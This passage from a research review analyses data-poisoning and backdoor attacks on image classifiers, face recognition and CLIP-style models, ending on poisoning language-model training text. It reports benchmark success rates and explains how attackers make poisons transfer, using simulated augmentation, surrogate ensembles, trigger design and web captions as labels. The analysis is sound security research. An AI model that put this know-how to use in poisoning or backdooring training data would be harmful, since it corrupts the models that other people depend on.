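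With fixed features, feature collision and gradient matching are nearly equivalent, because a poison whose features coincide with the target's has a perfectly aligned gradient. When all layers are trained, the gradient has entries for every layer, so aligning it depends on more than the final features. That would help explain why gradient matching can succeed in training from scratch, where feature collision fails.

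The numbers in the example are made up, but there is reason to expect the surrogate and victim to differ in this direction. The poison looks to a person like a photo of a harmless bag, and a good classifier should treat it as one. Features of $(0.9, 0.1)$ are a mistake that the optimizer found by searching that particular surrogate. A victim whose network doesn't make the mistake is immune to the poison, even without a defense. Knowing the victim therefore largely means knowing which mistakes it makes. This matches *Poison Frogs!*, which found that the single poison stopped working when retraining repaired the early layers.

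The less a poison is disguised, the less its maker seems to need to know about the victim's model. The 30% watermark partly returns to the clerk's method by putting some of the target's own pixels in the poison, so retraining cannot easily separate the poison from the target. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that some published "clean-label" poisons were not clean. One feature-collision poison, made from an image of a cat, was no longer recognizable. When they held every attack they tested to a bound of 8, all became less effective. Geiping and colleagues report that they needed larger pixel changes, with a bound of 32, to attack a commercial training service that hid its architecture. This fits the idea that visible changes can make up for missing knowledge, but the evidence is thin, because they tested a single case against one service and also used a bound of 32 on one small network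 whose architecture they knew.

Attackers can have reasons other than disguise to optimize a poison. In an attack by Muñoz-González and colleagues, the attacker could choose the labels but still optimized the inputs. The attack copied training examples, switched their labels, and then used gradients to adjust the inputs to do as much damage as possible. On handwritten digits, with fewer than 6% of the examples poisoned, this almost doubled the classifier's error rate and was much more effective than switching labels at random. The argument about disguise applies to targeted attacks, where a single photo has the right gradient. No such photo exists for this attack, because its goal was to lower overall accuracy.

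To use a mislabelled target, the clerk still needs a photo of his suitcase that resembles the one the airport's camera will take. The two won't be identical pixel for pixel. In the example, his photo might have the features $(0.95, 0.1)$ and the camera's $(1, 0)$. But a competent classifier gives similar features to two photos of the same suitcase, because its developers trained it to recognize objects under different light and from different angles. He can count on that similarity in nearly any network the airport might choose, whereas a disguised poison has features similar to its target's only in networks that share the surrogate's mistakes.

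## How much optimized poisons lose when the attacker's assumptions are wrong

In practice, disguised poisons can also affect the surrogate and the victim differently, and researchers have measured how often this happens. In 2021 Schwarzschild and colleagues ran the same tests on six published attacks, because the original papers' set-ups differed too much to compare their results. One paper reported only ten trials on CIFAR-10. Others tested a single pair of classes or reused the same trained networks for every trial.

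### Six attacks, one benchmark

The benchmark tests every attack on the same 100 randomly drawn cases, each with a target photo and a set of photos to alter. The attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255, and computes the poisons on one trained network, a ResNet-18.

In the transfer-learning test, the victim freezes a network trained on CIFAR-100 (small photos in a hundred classes) and trains a new last layer on 2,500 photos from CIFAR-10, of which 25 are poisons. The white-box victim uses the same network as the attacker. The black-box victim uses a VGG11 or a MobileNetV2, two networks with different layouts, and the score is the average of the two. In the from-scratch test, the victim starts from random weights and trains on all 50,000 photos, including 500 poisons, and the score is averaged over all three architectures.

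The benchmark includes feature collision, gradient matching, the convex-polytope attack and Bullseye Polytope. The convex-polytope attack surrounds the target with poisons in feature space, and Bullseye Polytope refines it by trying to put the target in the middle of those poisons. The other two attacks plant backdoors. In the clean-label backdoor attack, the attacker alters photos to make them hard for a network to recognize, then adds the trigger patch. In the hidden-trigger attack, the attacker gives ordinary-looking photos the features of photos with the patch, so the patch never appears in the training set.

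| Attack | Transfer learning, white-box | Transfer learning, black-box | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

On TinyImageNet, which is harder than CIFAR-10 and has more classes, Bullseye Polytope's success rate falls from 100% to 10.5% when the victim's network has a different architecture than the attacker assumed. Feature collision falls from 49% to 2%. An appendix gives lower CIFAR-10 figures for feature collision, but they also show a drop, from 16% to 3.5%. The two backdoor attacks do about equally badly in both transfer-learning tests, so their success rates have little room to fall.

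The black-box attacker in these tests still knows a lot about the victim. The victims' networks learned from the same CIFAR-100 photos as the surrogate, with the same optimizer and augmentation, and the attacker has the exact target photo. Of the seven things worth knowing about a victim, this attacker is wrong about little besides the architecture and its parameters. An attacker who also guessed wrong about the training details or the target photo would presumably do worse than 8.5%.

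All six attacks in the benchmark are clean-label, so comparing optimized poisons with mislabelled ones requires other experiments. A low black-box score in the table doesn't show that a mislabelled photo would have done better.

### Harder victims and ignorant attackers

Schwarzschild and colleagues also reproduced four of the attacks roughly as first published and then changed one part of the set-up at a time.

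| Set-up | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Hidden-trigger backdoor | Clean-label backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first published | 92% | 88% | 69% | 86% |
| Augmentation, Adam optimizer | 42% | 37% | not tested | not tested |
| Augmentation, SGD optimizer | 51% | 12% | 11% | 1% |
| ResNet-18 as victim | 4% | 88% (no change) | 18% | 80% |
| Victim's architecture differs from surrogate's | 4% | 16% | 2% | 86% (no change) |
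| Target photo mirrored | 7% | 40% | not tested | not tested |

Adam and SGD are two standard methods for turning gradients into training steps. The augmentation tests also included the usual rescaling of pixel values. For the convex polytope attack with SGD, the paper's text gives 19%, but its results table gives 12%.

Much of the loss shown in the table probably has a cause other than the attacker's wrong assumptions. For feature collision and the hidden-trigger attack, the victim is a ResNet-18 both in the test of that architecture and in the test with mismatched architectures. The hidden-trigger attack scored 18% in the first test and 2% in the second, which suggests that the attacker also computed the poisons on a ResNet-18 in the first test. If so, knowing the architecture added 16 points to the hidden-trigger attack's score and nothing to feature collision's, which was 4% in both tests.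 Most of the loss came from using a more accurate network as the victim. The original feature-collision test used a variant of the older AlexNet that classified 74% of ordinary test photos correctly, while a ResNet-18 trained just as simply got 87%. The more accurate network presumably makes fewer of the mistakes that disguised poisons exploit.

In the augmentation rows, the attacker also appears to have had the augmented network, because Schwarzschild and colleagues added augmentation to the training of the networks that the attacks start from. They conclude that models trained with SGD are much harder to poison than models trained with Adam. Their results support this for the convex polytope attack, whose success rate fell from 37% with Adam to 12% with SGD, but feature collision did slightly better against SGD.

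The clean-label backdoor attack is an exception. It scored 86% even across two different architectures, but fell to 1% under augmentation. Its poisons carry a visible trigger, a three-by-three-pixel patch in one corner, which stays the same whatever network the victim uses. Random crops and flips can move the patch or cut it off, which may be why the attack failed, though Schwarzschild and colleagues don't test that explanation. Replacing the patch with a different one of the same size also reduced success to 2%. So even the part of a poison that follows a fixed rule can depend on how the victim trains.

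### Wrong training details

Geiping and colleagues tested the effect of the attacker's ignorance more cleanly by changing what the attacker allowed for while keeping the victim the same. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 by gradient matching, with a pixel bound of 16. When neither side used augmentation, every attack succeeded. When the victim augmented its photos but the attacker had not allowed for it, success fell to 32.5%. When the attacker randomly shifted, cropped and flipped the poisons while computing them, success against the same kind of victim rose to 91.25%.

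These figures come from only ten target photos with eight victims each, and the standard error on the 32.5% is about 12 points, but the gap is still far too large to be chance. The repair takes almost no extra work, since the attacker needs no extra surrogate and differentiates through the crops and flips along with everything else. The attacker doesn't need to know which crop the victim will draw at each step, only that the victim uses the common kinds of augmentation, which is a safe guess about almost anyone who trains an image classifier. Geiping and colleagues simulated the same kinds that the victim used, so their test doesn't show what would happen if the victim used an unusual kind.

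An ensemble of eight surrogates, without simulated augmentation, reached 79%. The published table lists the victim in that test as not augmenting, but this is probably an error, because eight surrogates would then have done worse than one, and the caption presents the ensemble as an alternative to simulated augmentation. Either way, simulating the augmentation did at least as well as training seven more networks.

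Random noise in the gradients is another training detail that can matter. Some victims add it as a defence, so that no single photo has much influence on the model. In experiments by Geiping and colleagues, enough noise to push the attack below 15% success also lowered the victim's accuracy on ordinary photos by more than 20%. They report that an attacker who knows the noise level can counter the defence well by adding the same noise while matching gradients. An attacker can't guess that level as safely as they can guess that the victim uses random crops.

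Not knowing the clean training data did less harm. On ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues trained the surrogate on a random half of the photos and the victim on a different random half, which also removed about half the poisons. Four out of five attacks succeeded. With 70% of the data removed on each side, three out of five did. When the surrogate was trained on all the data and only the victim's data was reduced, five out of five attacks succeeded with half removed and three out of five with 70% removed. Five runs per case are too few to tell these cases apart. Both sides also drew on the same collection, so the attacker lacked some of the victim's photos but had others of the same kind. An attacker who trained a surrogate on holiday pictures of suitcases to poison a classifier of airport footage would face a larger mismatch.

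### Wrong architecture

A wrong architecture is harder to repair. Using the from-scratch test of the 2021 benchmark, Geiping and colleagues computed poisons on ResNet-18 networks and on a mixed ensemble:

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNetV2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

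Schwarzschild and colleagues report 25% for the single-surrogate attack on MobileNetV2, where Geiping and colleagues report 36%, but they agree on the other two architectures. Adding more surrogates of the same architecture helped against that architecture but not against the others. The attack worked on VGG11 once VGG11 was among the surrogates. The mixed ensemble shows that an attacker who has only a short list of architectures the victim might be using can cover them all with one set of poisons, with hardly any loss on each. It doesn't show that the poisons would work on an architecture missing from the list, since the test included no such victims.

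One drawback of using an ensemble is the extra computation. Six surrogates need six training runs, and every step of the poison calculation has to use all six models. Geiping and colleagues did not use ensembles on ImageNet for this reason. An attacker could probably avoid much of the training by downloading public networks of several types, but each optimization step would still take more computation than with a single surrogate.

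An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture may also need more poisons. Schwarzschild and colleagues computed feature collisions on several architectures at once and tested them on transfer-learning victims. With 50 poisons, the ensemble raised black-box success from 7% to 19.5%. With 250 poisons, black-box success rose from 17% to 69%, but white-box success fell from 93% to 79%, presumably because the poisons no longer fit any one network as closely. For the convex polytope attack with 250 poisons, the ensemble raised black-box success from 5% to 37%.

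But 250 poisons are a tenth of that victim's training set and as many photos as each class contains. To estimate how many photos an attacker might plausibly supply, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The most common source accounted for 5 to 14 of the first 100 results. They consider even their standard 25 poisons a large budget. On these figures, the ensemble compensates for not knowing the architecture mainly when the attacker controls an implausibly large share of the data.

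The choice of a single surrogate also matters. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2019) studied poisons that lower a classifier's overall accuracy, using simple classifiers trained to tell handwritten eights from nines. The training set had 500 images, to which the attacker added up to 125 poisons. Each type of classifier had a complex version, free to fit the training data closely, and a simpler, more restricted one. The best surrogate usually matched the victim's complexity, though some simple surrogates transferred better to linear classifiers. The poisons' success relative to a white-box attack rose with the cosine similarity between the surrogate's and the victim's gradients, the same kind of quantity that gradient matching tries to raise. In a few pairings, the surrogate's poisons did more damage than poisons computed on the victim itself, apparently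 because a smoother surrogate led the optimizer to a better solution. Neural networks withstood poisons from the simplest linear surrogates fairly well. These experiments used small models and large poison budgets, but the result fits the later one for VGG11. The attacker needs a surrogate whose gradients resemble the victim's, but the two models don't have to be identical.

Geiping and colleagues came closest to a field test when they attacked Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a classifier on a customer's photos without revealing the architecture or the training settings. They uploaded nearly 950,000 ImageNet photos, 0.1% of them poisoned to make the service label one photo of an otter as a Labrador retriever. They optimized the poisons on a ResNet-18 surrogate with a pixel bound of 32, four times the benchmark's. The service trained a model five times, and the Labrador label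 was among the model's top five guesses every time and was its first guess once.

Elsewhere in the paper, an attack succeeds only if the wrong label ranks first. By that standard, the success rate here is one in five, measured on a single target. The attack clearly moved the model in the intended direction, which is notable given how little the attacker knew about it. But an airport acts on the top label, so a suitcase that the classifier ranks as "inspect" first and "safe" second still gets opened. The surrogate was also trained on the same photos as the service's model, so the attacker was missing only the architecture and training details.

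### Wrong view of the target

The last single-change test alters the target photo. Schwarzschild and colleagues computed poisons for one photo, then tested the victim model on that photo's mirror image. The success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 7%, and that of convex polytope from 88% to 40%. They used mirror images because CIFAR-10 has no second photo of the same object, and they argue that a real change in lighting or angle would reduce success at least as much.

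That argument is weakened by the fact that the networks in this test were trained without augmentation, so they were never trained to treat a photo and its mirror image alike. Most victims now flip their training photos at random, so their models should respond to a mirrored target much more as they would to the original. The 7% therefore probably overstates the effect of mirroring on a modern victim's model, though it is little evidence of how that model would respond to a different camera angle.

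An ensemble of networks doesn't solve this problem, because it varies the model but not the photo. The attacker could instead compute the poisons for several photos of the suitcase at once. Geiping and colleagues tested gradient matching with several targets, using unrelated photos from one class. With 1% of the training set poisoned, the success rate was 90% for one target, 65% per target for two, and 36% per target for four. Poisoning 4% raised the four-target rate to 65%. Photos of one suitcase have more in common than photos of four different dogs, so the attacker should need fewer extra poisons than this, but the experiment doesn't measure how many.

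The attacker may also be wrong about how much data the victim will train on. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% and increased the training set from 500 photos to 50,000, with each attack in its original set-up. The success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%, while feature collision rose from 46% to 78% and the clean-label backdoor attack from 6% to 92%. A success rate measured with 1% of the data poisoned therefore can't be assumed to hold for a dataset of another size, and it may be too high or too low depending on the attack.

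### Targets that resist an informed attacker

The benchmark and the attacks it compares are several years old, but later work still relies on it. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite it as evidence that attacks do much worse on models the attacker doesn't know. Their own attacker knows the clean training data, the architecture, the training scheme and the target photo, and only the victim's random starting values vary. They then ask how much success differs from one target to the next.

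The success of gradient matching varies widely from one attack to another. One experiment used it to try to make victim models misclassify 100 CIFAR-10 photos of aeroplanes as each of the other nine classes, testing each attack on eight victims. The average success rate was 79%. Of the 900 attacks, 59% succeeded against all eight victims, while 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time. An attacker who wants one particular photo misclassified may therefore have poor odds even with nearly complete knowledge of the victim.

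Xu and colleagues can partly predict which photos are hard to poison from training on clean data alone. They train $M$ networks from different random starts, for $N$ passes over the data each, and count how often the target gets its correct label $y^t$:

$$\mathrm{EPA}(x^t)=\frac{\text{number of pairs }(m,n)\text{ for which }F_{m,n}(x^t)=y^t}{M\,N}$$

Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is the share of correct predictions for a photo across all networks and training passes, where $F_{m,n}$ is network $m$ after pass $n$. A photo that networks learn early and never get wrong scores near 1, and one whose predicted label keeps changing scores lower. The CIFAR-10 scores came from 100 networks and 40 passes. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 aeroplane photos with the highest scores and 94% of the time on the 50 with the lowest. A finished network's confidence in the correct label was no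 substitute for EPA, because photos with almost equal confidence could be easy or hard to poison.

This contrast should be discounted somewhat, because networks often misclassify low-scoring photos without any poisoning, sometimes giving them the label the attacker wants. Across all ten classes, a clean model gave the attacker's label in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of photo and label. Xu and colleagues removed these for a later analysis but don't report doing so for the main comparison. The score also predicts success much less well for ordinary photos than for extreme ones. Over 200 randomly drawn aeroplanes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, though it was −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope. On TinyImageNet the score failed, and the lowest-scoring photos were sometimes the hardest to poison.

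More poisons did not make up for a difficult target. For ten of the highest-scoring photos, raising the poisoned share from 1% to 5% increased success only from 64% to 73%. For ten of the lowest-scoring photos, attacks succeeded 70% of the time with just 0.1% poisoned. Anyone with a good surrogate and the clean data can calculate the score. An attacker could use it to pick easy targets, but it would not help one who needs a specific image misclassified.

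For attacks on overall accuracy, there is a limit that no amount of knowledge removes. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, start from the fact that training can settle on parameters $w$ only if the average gradient there is zero. Suppose the attacker wants logistic regression to end at some bad $w$. The clean examples produce an average gradient $g$ at that point, which the poisons have to cancel. But the inner product of $w$ with one poison's gradient can never go below about −0.28, whatever the poison contains. If $\rho$ is the number of poisons per clean example, the attacker therefore needs

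$$\rho\;\ge\;\frac{\langle w,g\rangle}{0.28}$$

With an invented value of 0.014 for $\langle w,g\rangle$, the attacker would need five poisons for every hundred clean examples, even with a copy of the victim's code, data and random seed. The bound applies to one particular $w$, and an attacker who only wants low accuracy can aim for whichever bad model requires the fewest poisons. Least-squares regression has no such minimum, because a single extreme example can have an arbitrarily large gradient. Xu and colleagues adapt the bound to neural networks as another rough predictor of which wrong label is hardest to induce, and find that it usually, though not always, predicts correctly.

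## Backdoors planted with changed labels

The airport clerk could get one suitcase through by filing its photo under "safe", but a backdoor would let him get any suitcase through. To plant a dirty-label backdoor with heuristic poisons, he would photograph many different suspicious bags, each with a yellow sticker on it, and file the photos under "safe". Once the airport had trained its model on them, he would put a yellow sticker on any bag he wanted it to pass.

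### What training learns from a sticker

The airport trains its classifier as usual, looking for parameters that fit every photo's label. The bag in a poison doesn't help predict the label "safe", because thousands of clean photos show similar bags with the label "inspect". The sticker helps a great deal, since it appears in all the poisons and in almost no other photo. A classifier that treats the sticker as a sign of "safe", and otherwise goes by the bag, fits both the poisons and the clean photos.

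Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, work out the size of this effect for an ideal classifier, one that has learned exactly how often each label goes with each kind of photo. It gives a photo $x$ the attacker's label with probability

$$\mu(x)=\frac{(1-\rho)\,p(x)\,\mu_0(x)+\rho\,\tilde p(x)}{(1-\rho)\,p(x)+\rho\,\tilde p(x)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the poisoned share of the training set, $p(x)$ is how common photos like $x$ are among the clean photos, $\tilde p(x)$ is how common they are among the poisons, and $\mu_0(x)$ is the probability the same classifier would have given without poisoning.

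In an invented example, the training set contains 50 poisons and 5 clean photos that happen to show a suspicious bag with a similar sticker, correctly labelled "inspect". For a bag of this kind, 50 of the 55 matching photos have the label "safe", so $\mu(x)$ is 91%. If the sticker were a common airline tag that appeared in 450 clean photos of suspicious bags instead of 5, $\mu(x)$ would be 10%. For a suspicious bag without a sticker, $\tilde p(x)$ is zero and the formula reduces to $\mu_0(x)$, which is why a backdoor hardly affects accuracy on ordinary inputs.

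The formula has no term for the architecture, the parameters or the training details. A real network isn't ideal, though, and has to recognize the sticker on a bag it has never seen. The logistic regression example from earlier can be extended to cover this. Suppose the features of a photo consist of one part for the bag and another for the sticker. Poison $i$ has features $(b_i, s)$, and a new bag with the sticker has $(b, s)$. Training on the poison raises the new bag's score in proportion to

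$$\langle (b,s),(b_i,s)\rangle=\langle b,b_i\rangle+\|s\|^2$$

The first term varies from bag to bag, and the clean photos counteract it. The second term is the same positive number for every poison. A different network would have a different $s$, but the poisons and the new bag would still share it. Real networks don't separate features this neatly, but the contrast with a disguised poison holds because yellow stickers resemble each other in any network that can detect them.

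Measurements during training fit this account fairly well. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, blended a pattern into CIFAR-10 photos and found that the poisons' gradients were much more closely aligned with one another than the clean photos' gradients were, especially early in training. The loss on the poisons also fell faster. When only 0.1% of the photos were poisoned, however, the poisons' combined gradient was too small to dominate the updates.

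### BadNets

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used this recipe on handwritten digits. They copied some training images, brightened a single pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner, and gave the copies a wrong label. With the single pixel, they tried all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. In every case, the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.9% of the test images that carried the trigger, and its error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

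Gu and colleagues then turned to US traffic signs, with triggers about the size of a Post-it note. The network classified between 90% and 94% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, depending on whether the trigger was a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. They also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

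The two networks detected their triggers differently. The digit network had developed filters for the trigger in its first layer. Gu and colleagues found no such filters in the traffic-sign network, but its last convolutional layer had neurons that responded only to the trigger. Both networks learned these detectors during training, without the attacker having to design them.

*BadNets* is weaker evidence about low-knowledge attackers than its reputation suggests, though. Its attacker is either the company that trains the model on the user's behalf or someone who offers a finished model for download. Such an attacker knows the architecture, holds the training data and can change the training settings. In some of the digit attacks, Gu and colleagues had to adjust the step size and batch size before training would converge. Their experiments show that networks learn triggers very readily, but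 not that an outsider could rely on this.

### An attacker who doesn't know the model

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an outside attacker who doesn't know the model's architecture, parameters or training set and can add only a few poisons. The attacker wants to fool a face-recognition system that controls access to a building into identifying them as a particular employee.

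Chen and colleagues used around 600,000 face images of 1,283 people. They divided the images into separate sets for training, making poisons and testing, so the attacker made the poisons without using the victim's training images. They attacked DeepID, which the victim trained from scratch, and VGG-Face, a pretrained network in which the victim retrained only the last layer. They counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the wrong person a probability above 0.85.

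In the simplest attack, the attacker makes five copies of one face photo, adds slight random noise to each, and labels them all with another person's name. The other attacks use triggers that work on any face: a Hello Kitty picture or a random pattern blended faintly into the whole image, or a pair of glasses pasted over the eyes.

| Trigger | DeepID, trained from scratch | VGG-Face, new last layer only |
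|---|---|---|
| One face photo with slight noise | 5 poisons: 100% | 5 poisons: 100% |
| Hello Kitty, 5% opacity in the poisons and 20% at test | 230 poisons: 96% | 1,154 poisons: 93% |
| Random pattern, 20% opacity in the poisons and 50% at test | 115 poisons: 97% | 11 poisons: 99.9% |
| Purple sunglasses, medium size | 57 poisons: about 90% | 230 poisons: 93% |

The same triggers worked on both victims but needed very different numbers of poisons. On the pretrained network, the Hello Kitty trigger needed about five times as many poisons as on the other victim, while the random pattern needed roughly a tenth as many. An attacker who doesn't know which kind of victim they face therefore can't tell whether a dozen poisons will be enough or a thousand are needed, and has to add more than may be necessary.

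The choice of trigger mattered as much as the choice of victim. Chen and colleagues made the glasses faint in the poisons and solid at test time. With 57 poisons, purple sunglasses still gave over 90% attack success, while large black-framed glasses gave 7%. With 577 poisons, every pair of glasses they tried exceeded 90%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses work better because they cover more of the face.

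Two features of the set-up make the attack look better than it otherwise would. The single-photo version was tested on the same photo and noisy copies of it, with no pixel off by more than 5 out of 255. A real camera produces much more variation, so the 100% success rate does not show whether a new photo of the same face would work. The 57 poisons are also only about one in ten thousand of all the images, but the average person in the collection has fewer than 500 photos, so the poisons make up more than a tenth of the images under the target's name. Someone who looked through that folder might well notice them.

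Chen and colleagues also ran a more realistic test with real glasses. Five people wore them and were photographed from five angles. To test an attack by one person, the researchers poisoned the training set with the 20 photos of the other four, plus digitally edited photos. With sunglasses and 40 poisons in total, the attack worked from every angle for two of the five people. For the other three, the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200 poisons. With reading glasses and 80 poisons, each person succeeded from at least one angle, which may be enough to get through a door with face recognition if the attacker can try again.

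### Other architectures, smaller budgets and recent attacks

Wu and colleagues later compared backdoor attacks on a larger scale, with four architectures and poisoned shares from 0.1% to 10%. They examined the effect of architecture more closely by testing five triggers on three networks. The blended pattern had similar success on all three. The patch from *BadNets* was also effective on all three, particularly VGG19-BN. (Gradient matching with a ResNet-18 surrogate did worst on the related VGG11.) The other three triggers, which are more elaborate and vary from photo to photo, generally did worse on VGG19-BN than on the other two networks. That fits the explanation above, because poisons with varying patterns have less in common for the network to learn.

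Without a defence, attack success mostly rose with the share of photos poisoned. Wu and colleagues also tested whether a trained surrogate model helps the attacker choose which photos to poison. With 1% of the photos poisoned, random choice was about as good as the best of three model-based rules and generally better than the other two. With 10% poisoned, the choice of method made little difference. An attacker would have gained almost nothing from a surrogate here, though attacks using randomly chosen photos can vary widely in success from one run to the next.

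In *The Eminence in Shadow*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) class both the patch and the blended pattern as independent of the victim's model and data. They also report that a success rate above 90% requires poisoning 7% of the training set, much more than Chen and colleagues reported. The two papers used different images, numbers of classes and trigger sizes, so neither figure is a reliable guide for another dataset.

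Their own attack needs far fewer poisons. It assumes the attacker has no access to the victim's model, so it optimizes the trigger on a surrogate. The trigger is designed to put every image carrying it in the sparsely populated region between classes, where a few mislabelled examples can move the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, they report success after poisoning 0.01% of the training set, or five images. When the victim's architecture differed from the surrogate's, mislabelled poisons of this kind still succeeded at least 99.7% of the time on convolutional networks and at least 91% on transformers, across three datasets.

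Wang and colleagues assume the same access but use optimization differently. Their attacker trains a generator that produces a different faint trigger for each photo, placed where clean photos are rare. Before any defence, the attack succeeds more than 99% of the time, about as often as simpler triggers can. Its advantage appears if the victim later fine-tunes on clean photos to erase the backdoor: its success rate then stays 50 to 85 percentage points above those of the strongest alternatives. But to compute the triggers, the attacker needs a trained classifier and clean photos, which are available because the dataset is public.

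Both of these attacks use optimized poisons, so they don't show that heuristic ones have improved. They do show that an attack can work without access to the victim's model and still rely on another model. Optimization can make a backdoor easier to plant or more durable, but the 2017 patch didn't need it.

### What the attacker still has to know

A heuristic backdoor requires some knowledge of the victim, most of it about the data:

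- The form of the input. A yellow sticker is useless if the airport's classifier turns out to work on X-ray images.
- The set of labels. The attacker must assign a label that the model really uses. In the face-recognition case, they need the name of someone whom the system recognizes and who has access to the building.
- How preprocessing and augmentation treat the trigger. Cropping can remove a patch in a corner, and rescaling can blur it away. Wu and colleagues found that the *BadNets* patch was an exception to the rule that networks learn poisons quickly, and they suspect that the patch was too small to withstand augmentation. The network did learn it in the end.
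- Where the trigger will be at test time. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on a patch in the top left corner also responded to one in the top right, but not to one in either bottom corner. On CIFAR-100 this pattern disappeared.
- How often something like the trigger occurs in clean data. Gu and colleagues checked that the corner they used was always dark in unaltered digits. An attacker without the data has to pick something that is obviously unusual.

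An attacker could guess most of this from what the system is for, and a large, distinctive trigger leaves room for error. None of the items requires a gradient. They still matter, because a wrong guess about augmentation or position can ruin an attack that would otherwise work on any architecture.

### Who controls the labels

The main objection is that these attacks depend on the attacker writing the labels, and many victims write their own. If the airport's staff label every incoming photo themselves, they will see a suspicious bag with a sticker on it and write "inspect", so the classifier won't learn what the clerk wants. Even incomplete checking can defeat the attack. In the invented example, staff who correct 45 of the 50 poisons leave only 5 of the 55 matching photos labeled "safe", and the probability of "safe" drops from 91% to 9%.

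An attacker who cannot change labels can use clean-label backdoors, but these require much of the optimization that changing labels avoids. A dirty-label attack requires less knowledge of the model but more control over the data.

Chen and colleagues answer the objection by pointing to insiders. Companies often employ their own staff to collect and label data, and since a few dozen poisons are enough, one dishonest or compromised employee could supply them. That is plausible, but it fits poorly with their threat model, in which the attacker knows neither the training data nor the network. Someone who can add labeled examples to the training set can probably also look at some of the training data, and perhaps ask a colleague which network the company uses. The experiments still count, because an attack that works without this knowledge will also work with it, but they don't establish that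 an insider would usually know so little.

A better answer is that some victims get their labels from outside sources. Antivirus services label the files that malware detectors learn from, as in the VirusTotal experiment described earlier. Language models learn from text in which an attacker can write both the trigger phrase and the response that follows it. Models that connect images with text learn from pictures on the web and whatever captions accompany them.

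### Captions as labels

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) studies image-text models such as OpenAI's CLIP. These models have one network for pictures and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training brings the embeddings of a picture and its caption closer together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. To classify a picture, the user compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest. The millions of training pairs come from the web, and nobody reviews them one by one. Anyone who puts a picture online also chooses its caption, so an attacker can control the label without breaking into any system.

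For a targeted attack, Carlini and Terzis paired one picture with several captions that mention the target class, such as basketball. The captions have to vary because training could reduce the mismatch with a single false caption by moving the caption's embedding, which would leave the picture correctly classified. With many different captions, it is easier to move the picture's embedding.

With three poisons among 3 million pairs, the model assigned the target picture to an arbitrarily chosen one of 1,000 classes 40% of the time. With 15 poisons among 15 million pairs, the attack succeeded 20% of the time. Carlini and Terzis conclude that the larger dataset is not much harder to poison. That seems generous, since the same share of poisons succeeded half as often. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) also found the attack more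 successful on 1 million pairs than on 3 million.

A backdoor took more poisons. About half of the attacks succeeded with a small checkerboard patch on 300 different pictures, 0.01% of the 3 million. Measuring each success rate meant training 32 models, so for further tests Carlini and Terzis measured how similar the model's embeddings of two patched pictures were. By this measure, 300 poisons worked equally well in datasets from 50,000 to 3 million pairs, while 75 poisons became less effective beyond a million. For these backdoors, the number of poisons mattered more than their share of the dataset, at least over that range. Patches of 2 by 2 pixels failed, and patches of 4 by 4 began to work.

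The size of the victim's model also mattered. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million consistently did. A network evidently needs spare capacity to learn the trigger along with everything else. This effect of size counts against the claim that architecture is irrelevant, but it helps the attacker, because victims who want accurate models tend to train large ones.

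The attacker in these experiments knows more than the threat model of Chen and colleagues allows. Carlini and Terzis searched the victim's training set for captions containing the name of the class. They also had a second method, reusing the 80 phrasings CLIP uses to describe each class, which requires knowing how the victim will use the model. They applied only the search method to backdoors. *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) also takes its captions from the training set and cites four earlier papers that did the same. Captions written from scratch, such as "a photo of a basketball", require no inside knowledge and would probably work too, but these experiments don't test them separately.

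The attacker controls the captions only if the victim collects the attacker's pages and keeps the captions it finds there. If the victim uses its own model to write new captions, these replace the attacker's false ones, and the attacker controls only the images.

Careful labelling doesn't always protect a victim, however. Many developers download an image-text model and train only a small classifier on top of it, using their own photos and labels. Carlini and Terzis tested this with 50,000 correctly labelled photos. The targeted attack succeeded on the classifier exactly when it succeeded on the image-text model itself, because the picture already had the wrong embedding before the victim labelled anything. Some backdoors, though, worked when the image-text model did the classifying but failed once the victim trained a separate classifier.

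## Text planted in language-model training data

An image-text model learns from pictures and captions, so a victim who distrusts the captions can throw them out and write new ones. A language model learns from running text, which has no separate labels to replace. Software called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and training teaches the model to predict each token from the ones before it. For a document with tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, the loss is

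$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives a token when its parameters are $\theta$. Each token is the label for the text in front of it. Someone who writes "bags with a yellow sticker are safe" has supplied both an input, "bags with a yellow sticker are", and its label, "safe". Whoever writes a document therefore also writes what the model learns to produce.

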